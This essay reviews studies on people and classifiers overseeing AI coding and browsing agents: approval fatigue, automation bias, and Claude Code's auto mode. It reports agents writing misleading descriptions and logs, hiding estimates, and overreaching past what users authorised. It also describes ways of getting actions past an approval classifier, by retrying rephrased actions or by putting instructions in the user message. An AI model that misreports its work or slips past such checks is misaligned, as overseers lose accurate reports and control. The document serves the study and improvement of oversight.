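Agents seem to do better at describing code changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' pull request descriptions generally match their edits. On one measure of similarity in meaning, agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93. However, similarity measures may miss a single wrong word. A description saying that the date function accepts 29 February 1900 would probably score about the same as one saying that it rejects the date. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*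 (2026) warns that agents could produce many misleading descriptions because they write them without human oversight.

A maintainer can check a description of the patch against the patch itself, but she needs the test runner's record to know whether the agent ran the tests.

### An interface that made people faster and more confident

People who are given an agent's log may still miss the errors in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

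In the first study, participants used the existing interface, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. They found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One participant believed a log entry showing that three items had been added to an online shopping cart, but the cart contained only two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, six of them because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this.

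The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a paragraph with links to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised the agent's wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the specification.

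Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because the steps can look sensible even if the agent carried one out badly. However, the specification took longer to use, and participants did different tasks with each design, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were.

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log and linked each requirement to the supporting text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both this interface and a version of the original:

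| Measure | Original | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size expresses each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results vary. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. There were so few participants that all three intervals are wide, and even the gain in speed could be due to chance.

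Some of the false confidence may have come from the new interface's reliance on the agent's log. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand and followed the log even where it was wrong, so participants saw a green tick if the log wrongly said that the agent had met a requirement. Hossain and colleagues' ledger used independently recorded events, and its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than log users' confidence did. The two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that the independent record was the reason, but a tick that merely repeats the agent's claim is clearly a bad idea.

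### Checks that could not have exposed the defect

People also make mistakes when they investigate for themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

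Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 such tasks with a recorded outcome. They looked for problems beyond the required check in 65 tasks, but produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35, and misread that evidence in five of those. In 79% of the tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

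One task shows why more checking doesn't always help. The code had to total each member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example couldn't reveal this, and neither could testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect, which was the easiest to find. Only one of 12 fixed the hardest, in which the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes.

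Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second half, but the checks they did run were more often relevant to the task. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

A visible failure may also have made people briefly more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative.

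These were small exercises with planted defects, and most participants had only intermediate programming skills. A maintainer who knows her project would probably do better, but she could still make the same mistake with the date function. If its tests cover only 2023 and 2024, they will pass whether or not the function handles 1900 correctly, so rerunning them won't help her find out.

### A good proposal for the date function

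Suppose the reviewing agent proposes its fix for the leap-year bug. Based on these findings, the maintainer could receive something like this:

```
YOUR LIMITS (quoted from the project's instructions)
  "Fix bugs only in files the pull request already changes."

CHANGE (complete patch)
  dates.py, line 14
  - leap = year % 4 == 0
  + leap = year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

EFFECTS (recorded by the test runner, on a copy)
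  29 Feb 1900    before: accepted    after: rejected
  29 Feb 2000    before: accepted    after: accepted
  Files changed: dates.py

IF YOU APPROVE
  The executor pushes this patch to the contributor's branch.
  GitHub may notify the contributor.

AGENT'S EXPLANATION (not checked)
  "The old rule treated every fourth year as a leap year."

UNKNOWN
  No test covers other code that calls this function.
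  The project does not say which calendar applies before 1583.
```

Nobody has tested this layout, but each part addresses a problem from the studies. The limits come first, in their original words, because a reader can't recognise a cumulative violation without knowing what the user prohibited. The limits also help the reader judge whether an action matches what the user wanted, which permissions alone don't show. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, found that software practitioners care about this as well as whether the agent may take the action. Here, the maintainer can see that the patch stays within the one file.

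The approver needs to see the complete patch because a short description hides too much. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt included the exact details. In tests by Wu and colleagues, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7% when the approving model was no longer shown how file contents had changed.

The proposal lists two dates under "Effects" because each could reveal a mistake. The first shows that the patch fixes the bug. Because 2000 was a leap year, the second would expose an overcorrection that rejected every century year. "All tests pass" would be less useful to the maintainer, even if true, because she would not know whether any test covered a century year. The proposal also lists the side effects of approval, the push and the notification, because they don't appear in the patch.

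Each heading names a source so that the maintainer can tell a recorded result from the agent's claim. In a working system, she could also click a result to open the test record behind it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking every claimed outcome to the action that verified it, and marking any claim that has no such action. Software outside the agent should supply the source labels, as with the record of which path a run took.

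The last part shows gaps and assumptions. In the aquarium task, the line "youth price not found, estimated" would have alerted the participants who didn't notice that the price was a guess. Software can list some unknowns automatically, such as missing log entries or code that no test ran. Assumptions are harder to list, because the agent may have to report them itself and may not realise that it made any. An empty list therefore doesn't show that the agent made no assumptions. Two participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study suspected that a summary with few or no assumptions had left some out.

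## What happens when approval is rushed

A maintainer may approve a clear, complete proposal without reading it because it is the sixtieth that day, because she has five minutes before a meeting, or because the agent's last 59 fixes were all good. These are different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Approval fatigue builds up as an approver answers more requests. Lack of time is a separate problem, since even a rested approver has to skim if she has ten minutes to review 40 proposals. Automation bias is too much trust in the machine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it as accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. It can affect the first review of the morning as much as the last, because it doesn't depend on fatigue.

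| Cause | How it would show | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | She catches less as requests add up, and recovers after a break | Fewer requests |
| Too little time | She catches more when she has longer | Less work, or more people to share it |
| Automation bias | She misses errors even when fresh and unhurried | Forming her own view before she sees the agent's |

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The click looks the same in each case, so a tool that stops asking because the user has said yes 20 times may be treating exhaustion as consent.

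Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the system didn't prompt her. An approval gate gives the maintainer a chance to avoid an error of commission by rejecting a bad fix, but it doesn't prevent errors of omission. If the reviewing agent overlooks a security hole in the stranger's pull request, she gets no proposal about it and may assume that the code is fine.

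An experiment with radiologists suggests how strong the bias can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment doesn't show how they would have done without suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. Still, expertise reduced the problem without removing it, so senior maintainers may not be immune either.

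*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more when an output is harder to check. It also finds that explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex, while allowing that most of the requests are probably safe. Many people probably do click by reflex, but the approval rate can't show it. Suppose that ten of 1,000 requests are harmful:

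| Approver | Harmful requests approved, of 10 | Safe requests refused, of 990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 20 | 97% |
| Careless | 10 | 30 | 97% |

A careful approver and a careless one can both approve 97% of requests. The careful one may refuse a few safe requests because she wants the work done differently, while the careless one refuses a few at random and approves all the harmful ones. The approval rate would be evidence of carelessness only if more than 3% of requests were harmful, because the approver must then have approved some of them.

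Telling a careful approval from a rushed one requires knowing which requests are harmful. In ordinary use, nobody knows this until later, if at all. Testers can get around the problem by planting requests for which they already know the right decision and recording what the reviewer decides.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic ran such a test and published it in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code for most of its individual and team plans. In auto mode, a classifier decides on tool calls in place of the user.

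Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's decision. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two objected, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

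| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but it doesn't explain the low rate at the start, when testers had seen few prompts and had little chance to get tired of them.

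The decline is also a little uncertain. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers got past 50 prompts or whether the dangerous one appeared at a random point. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, they would make up more of the later answers, which would explain part of the decline.

The artificial setting may explain more of the testers' failure than fatigue does. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command wiped the disk. Approving a destructive command is less careless in a throwaway environment than on a company server. The low stakes wouldn't have made the classifier more lenient in the same way, so the setting could exaggerate both the testers' failure and the gap between them and the classifier.

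Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the result supported a decision to ask users less often. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands either side refused, and an approver who refused everything would score 100%. The study used only one kind of request, an obviously dangerous command inside a permission prompt. People would presumably do worse if the danger were subtle, though they might do better with a finished proposal that shows its effects.

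Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted the case against constant approval requests but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The 13.6% figure probably won't hold exactly for any other team, but a team that relies on permission prompts now has good reason to measure its own rate before assuming it is high.

### People who arrange not to be asked

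Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and that another 43% had rules for an interpreter, such as one allowing any command that starts with `python`. An interpreter rule is barely narrower than allowing everything, because Python runs whatever program the agent gives it, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

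The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also found that 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. This fits the 290 reports of file misuse, 80 of which involved users who had switched approval off.

These settings also affect how to read the 97%. The figure excludes the least careful sessions, where users have turned the prompts off, and many routine commands, which users have written rules for.

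Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is encouraging for propose-not-execute designs, since a plan, like a finished set of proposals, shows where the work is heading. But people reject plans for many reasons other than danger. The plan may have misunderstood the request, or reading it may have made the user realise that she wanted something else. Nobody planted harmful steps in the plans to test whether users would notice them, so the rejection rate shows only that people don't accept plans automatically.

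### Clinicians and AI-written drafts

Some health systems have AI draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician decides whether to send them. This is close to a propose-not-execute design, so it offers evidence about approving finished work.

Clinicians evidently don't send these drafts without review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real pilots few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them before sending. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reported a 19.4% rate of use among 75 healthcare professionals in New York. Frequent editing shows that clinicians engaged with the text, but they may have been adjusting the tone, so we can't tell how many factual errors they would have caught.

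Low catch rates are not inevitable. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

The clinician's task is easier than the maintainer's in two ways. Errors were common, so a clinician continued to find them as long as she kept reading, whereas a maintainer may approve 99 good proposals before she sees a bad one. A clinician checking her own dictation also knows what she meant to say. Even so, *For the record* notes that omissions are hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. Careful reading also takes time. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-written draft.

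Clinicians in the survey behind *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* also reported verifying only 70% of AI-drafted content on average, although most users had personally seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted the tools more checked less. The survey couldn't establish whether the rest went unchecked out of complacency or because experienced users knew which passages needed attention. Checking selectively would be a sensible use of limited time if they chose the right passages.

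### Code review under an order to double output

Even an alert, sceptical maintainer may have too much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

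The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
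| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Most of the human review that disappeared was review with comments. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while the number of silent approvals roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give, and to have approved the extra work with just a click. This is more like a shortage of time than fatigue in the narrow sense, though the records aren't enough to distinguish the two. A reviewer may also approve silently after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong.

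No damage showed up in the measures of code quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated review grew over the same period and may have caught what people no longer did, so these results may not mean that much of the earlier reviewing was unnecessary. The researchers also caution that the measures miss many defects and all slow decay in the code, so they rule out little more than a sudden collapse in quality. The company was an eager adopter with unlimited AI budgets, and other companies may respond differently.

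Reviewers don't appear to have rubber-stamped every AI-written change, and when they did engage with one, they seem to have reviewed it properly. After adjusting for author, month and size, the researchers found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, and received about 9% more human comments.

On public projects, people often merge agents' work without a second person's review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) looked at 230 merged pull requests by agents in established public repositories and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer other than the author. A developer who asked an agent for a change may well have read it before merging, but these pull requests have no record of an independent review.

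### What gets through at 200 proposals a day

Suppose the reviewing agents on a busy project send the maintainer 200 proposals a day, and 1% are harmful. That is two harmful proposals a day, or 500 in a year of 250 working days. The table applies two catch rates, 13.6% from Anthropic's testers and 75.8% from volunteers using Hossain and colleagues' ledger interface.

| | 13.6% caught | 75.8% caught |
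|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals applied per day | 1.73 | 0.48 |
| Harmful proposals applied per year | 432 | 121 |
| Chance of catching both on a day with two | 2% | 57% |

Reading all 200 would take an hour and 50 minutes at 33 seconds each, the median time with the ledger. It would take 15 hours at 4.5 minutes each, the time clinicians spent editing a draft.

The two catch rates come from different studies, so the gap between them doesn't measure the benefit of a better interface. Even with the conventional prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. But half of the volunteers' 12 requests were harmful, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous request during ordinary work, which is much more like the maintainer's day.

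She would therefore probably not sustain the 75.8% through 200 proposals, and she might not sustain the 13.6% either. If she caught 17% of the harmful proposals among her first 50 and 5% among the other 150, she would catch 8% on average and let 460 harmful proposals through a year.

A reviewer with a good catch rate can still create extra work by refusing legitimate proposals. If she refused them as often as the ledger's users did, about 14% of the time, somebody would have to rework or resubmit about 28 a day. The hour and 50 minutes doesn't include that work. Mistakes that a person catches also take time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) makes this point about drafted replies, drawing on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors.

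### Batches and caps

One remedy is to interrupt the maintainer less often. Instead of 200 separate requests, the system could send her five batches of 40 related changes. She would switch tasks less often and could see how the changes fit together. But she would still have just as much to read, and a harmful change may be easier to miss as item 27 of 40. A single "approve all" button would make this worse. Proposals are also more likely to go out of date while they wait for a batch to fill. If the system does use batches, it makes sense to put the changes that could do the most damage first, so she reviews them while she is fresh.

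A cap on the number of proposals reduces how much reviewers have to read, and it seems most justified where agents produce drafts that nobody needs. In the New York study, the system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never received a response, which added to the review burden. An agent that proposes a comment on every pull request, however trivial, wastes reviewers' attention in the same way.

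Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that beyond some point, sending a person more requests makes a system less safe. His simulation used 125 actions that he had labelled by hand and an imaginary reviewer whose attention fades according to this formula:

```
chance of catching a harmful request = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × requests beyond capacity)
```

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests catches every dangerous action among the first 25. After that, her chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. When the system sent her all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% and ran the rest automatically. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by burying a harmful request among routine ones. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*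 (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

Turan acknowledges that his result follows from the formula, which he assumed rather than measured. About two thirds of the actions he used were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The decline among Anthropic's testers gives the idea some support, although they started at 17%, while his reviewer starts at 100%.

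A cap in a propose-not-execute design also differs from Turan's filter because the extra proposals wait or expire, while his system runs whatever it doesn't send to the reviewer. The cap can therefore delay or lose useful work, but it doesn't reduce safety. The main objection is that somebody has to choose which proposals get reviewed. If it's first come, first served, a stranger who opens 50 junk pull requests can use up the day's allowance. A separate limit for each contributor would help, though the stranger could get around it by opening more accounts.

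According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft argued in a response to a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. There is less evidence than one might expect that people take more care when they get fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

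| How the system decided what to ask | Requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| It asked about every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model chose which actions to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, seven of the ten requests were overreaches. People spent longer on each one, about 12 seconds compared with eight, but still did not block more. The third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the system asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. Yan found that most of the overreach in this group went through because a person approved it.

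The session involved only about two minutes of decisions, so it hardly tested fatigue. Some of the overreach was harmless. Among people asked about every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan recruited some of the third group later than the others, which weakens that comparison. Still, the study suggests that reducing requests isn't enough if people don't know what to refuse.

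### Planted tests

A team can test its approver by planting harmful proposals. The executor must block these even if she approves them. Approving Anthropic's planted command, for example, ran nothing dangerous. One planted proposal among 200 adds half a minute to her day.

It takes a while to learn much from planted proposals. If a reviewer catches about three quarters of them, 20 tests give a 95% margin of error of about 19 percentage points, and 100 tests about eight. At one each working day, 100 tests take nearly five months. A hundred tests are enough to tell a catch rate of 14% from one of 76%, the difference that matters most, but too few to detect the effect of a small improvement in the interface.

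Testing a reviewer with planted errors may also make her more attentive. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who had found errors checked more thoroughly. Participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues caught more hidden defects right after a visible failure. It seems plausible that planted errors would have the same effect, but neither result shows this.

A more serious objection to testing approvers with planted proposals is that they may learn to recognise the tests. An approver who rejects a planted proposal to delete the whole repository might still miss a patch that gets one date wrong. The tests need to resemble the harm the team is worried about, and writing them takes skill. Approvers may also resent being tricked by colleagues, especially if a manager uses the scores to judge them. Telling them in advance that tests will occur, but not when, seems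 fairer and probably makes the results only slightly less accurate.

Teams need records of decisions to do any of this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that only 20% of surveyed developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

### A second approver

Requiring a second approver would often help a lot if the two people made independent mistakes. Two approvers who each catch 75.8% would together catch 94%. But a second inattentive person is a poor substitute for one attentive person, since two who each catch 13.6% would together catch only 25%. The extra approver also doubles the reading time, and if either can veto a proposal, wrongful refusals would rise from about 14% to as much as 26%.

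Two reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both see the same proposal and the same misleading comment may fool them both. Anthropic's study suggests that even a person's and a program's mistakes can overlap substantially. The testers refused six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, but would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The mistakes of two people with similar training might overlap even more.

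When two people must approve a change, each may also review it less carefully because the other will check it too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed review its approval requests less closely, which suggests that people ease off one check when they have another. Having the second person decide before seeing the first person's verdict should reduce this. Second approvers don't seem to have been tested directly on agents' proposals, so a sensible compromise is to use them only for changes that could do serious and permanent damage.

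If a project has more than one maintainer, they can take turns reviewing, which takes less total time than having several people read each proposal. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation to protect attention, along with training people to recognise their own fatigue. They also worry that reviewers will lose their skills over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less its operator practises the skills she needs when it fails. A maintainer who only approves patches may gradually lose the knowledge of the code that qualified her to review them. Spending time writing code herself would help her keep it.

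### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and intervene in, override, reverse or disregard what it does.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 14 would probably not cover an agent that reviews code for an open-source project, but it would probably cover an agent of the same design that read job applications and proposed rejections.

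Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone can realistically do it for every decision. A company could give its approver the power to reject any proposal, warn her about automation bias, and still give her only 20 minutes to read 200 proposals.

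## What happens when approval is automated

A team with more proposals than its approver can read may let software make some of the decisions. Software can stand in for the person in four ways, each with a typical error:

| Substitute | How it decides | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A program checks the action against conditions someone wrote in advance | The rule covers cases its author didn't foresee |
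| Reused approval | A program finds an earlier decision about matching material and applies it again | The comparison leaves out something that mattered |
| Model that selects | A model sends some actions to a person and lets the rest run | A harmful action looks routine, so nobody sees it |
| Model that approves | A model allows or blocks each action | The model reads the user's words as permission for more than she meant |

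A fixed rule or a reused approval applies a decision that a person made earlier about a different case, but when a model approves an action, no person has decided anything about it.

### Fixed rules and reused approvals

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where coding agents help scientists run computing jobs. By default, an agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because an unnoticed change to the agent's settings could loosen its permissions. Submitting a job always needs confirmation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

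A rule that approves changes based on a file's location is fast and predictable, and prompt injection can't override it. But because it checks only the location, it allows an agent to ruin a year of measurements inside the data directory. When rules conflict, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* gives prohibitions priority over permissions.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested rules and reuse by replaying past decisions. Their largest data set has 236,532 records from Wikimedia's translation tool, where people approved or edited machine-translated passages before publication. The replay reused an earlier decision when the source text, language pair and policy version all matched. The researchers then added a rule that skipped review for short passages that came from low-risk sources and passed automatic checks of terminology and structure.

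| | Reviews skipped | Disagreement with people's decisions, across all passages | Disagreement among skipped reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse only | 16.8% | 5.3% | about 32% |
| Reuse and the rule | 25.0% | 10.6% | about 42% |
| Added by the rule | 8.2 points | 5.2 points | about 63% |

In nearly two thirds of the cases where the rule skipped a review, the person had decided differently. The automatic checks couldn't tell whether a sentence read well. A search for patterns labeled 14% of the disagreements, mostly as cases where people had smoothed awkward wording or moved phrases. Nobody checked the labels by hand, and the other 86% have no explanation.

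A translator may polish a sentence that was already acceptable, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat these settings as stress tests and don't recommend them. Still, reuse alone went against the human decision in about a third of the cases it handled, even though the source text was identical. The comparison didn't cover the machine's draft or the surrounding article, either of which could change what a translator does.

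For code, by contrast, reuse saved only 0.9% of reviews because two pull requests are seldom the same. A rule that let documentation-only changes through raised that to 8.5%, and the outcome differed from the human decision in about 1% of the skipped reviews. A narrow rule about one kind of change therefore looks workable, but a documentation change that a person would approve at a glance could still misdirect a later agent that reads it.

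### Letting a model choose what a person sees

In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the developer labels each type of action by whether it is irreversible. Uploading a file is "always" irreversible, scrolling a page is "never", and clicking a button is "maybe". The system asks the user about every "always" action and runs every "never" action without asking. For each "maybe" action, a language model decides whether to ask the user. Deciding case by case makes sense for clicks, because one button might open a menu and another might buy a plane ticket.

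When this model requests approval for a harmless click, the user loses a few seconds. Wrongly letting a purchase through is much worse, because she doesn't learn that there was anything to decide. A team could estimate how often that happens by manually checking a random sample of the actions the model let through. The labels need checking too, since a developer might, for example, label opening a web page as "never" irreversible and forget that the request can carry a secret.

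An action can also escape a check after earlier versions of it fail. *Think Before You Act* (2026) adds checks to agents that change records such as flight bookings. Ordinary code checks the facts in the records, while a model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. If a proposed change fails, the agent gets the reason and tries again. After two failures, the system carries out the third version without checking it.

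That arrangement keeps the agent from getting stuck, which suits the paper's aim of helping agents complete tasks correctly. All eight models tested did better with the checks in simulated telephone support. If the same arrangement were used as an approval gate, however, it would reward an agent for persisting after a refusal. A gate that has refused twice should keep refusing or ask a person.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

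In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier answers Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for a tool call:

1. Tools that only read run at once, as do calls covered by the user's own narrow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, on the grounds that someone can review them through version control.
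3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Auto mode disables the user's broadest permission rules, such as one allowing any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous calls skip the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own action. It also removes the results of earlier calls, which may contain a prompt injection. A separate detector scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

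Each decision starts with a quick yes-or-no pass that leans towards blocking. Only the tool calls it flags get a second pass, in which the model reasons before answering. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. With the second pass, the figure fell to 0.4%.

The default settings contain more than 20 blocking rules. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security settings, running code from untrusted sources, and bypassing review on shared systems. The classifier must also decide whether the user authorised the particular action. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete branches on the shared server, auto mode should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

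After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the session returns to manual approval. If no user is present, the program stops.

Repeated attempts matter because the classifier sometimes misses a dangerous action. If it missed 17% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, at least one of three dangerous attempts would get through 43% of the time. Successive attempts at the same action are probably similar, so the real figure should be lower, but an agent that keeps rephrasing a dangerous action is still more likely to get it through than one that tries once.

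Auto mode began as an option and within months became the default, starting with individual and Team plans on 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended the default to every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. A project's own settings file can't turn the checks off. If it contains a setting meant to do so, the session starts in manual mode, which helps protect users when the project comes from a stranger. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again starting with individual and Team plans.

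### What the classifier missed

Anthropic's launch tests included 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The quick pass alone had missed only 6.6%, so adding the second pass reduced false alarms but missed more dangerous actions.

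In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

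The 52 cases can't show whether people would have done better. Some were included because an employee had refused the action, which biases the sample in people's favour.

Independent tests found the same weakness. In *Ajar* (2026), researchers had an agent propose particular tool calls and recorded whether auto mode allowed them. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instruction to make them came from the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the agent. It allowed every call when the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message. That is reasonable if the user wrote the message, but many automated workflows paste an issue or a pull request into it, and the classifier might then treat a stranger's text as the user's wishes.

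*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on server administration tasks where the request left it unclear how much the agent was allowed to do. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 such scenarios. Many of these actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. But the second route assumes that someone can review project edits later, and the test shows that this assumption fails when an edit takes effect before anyone reviews it.

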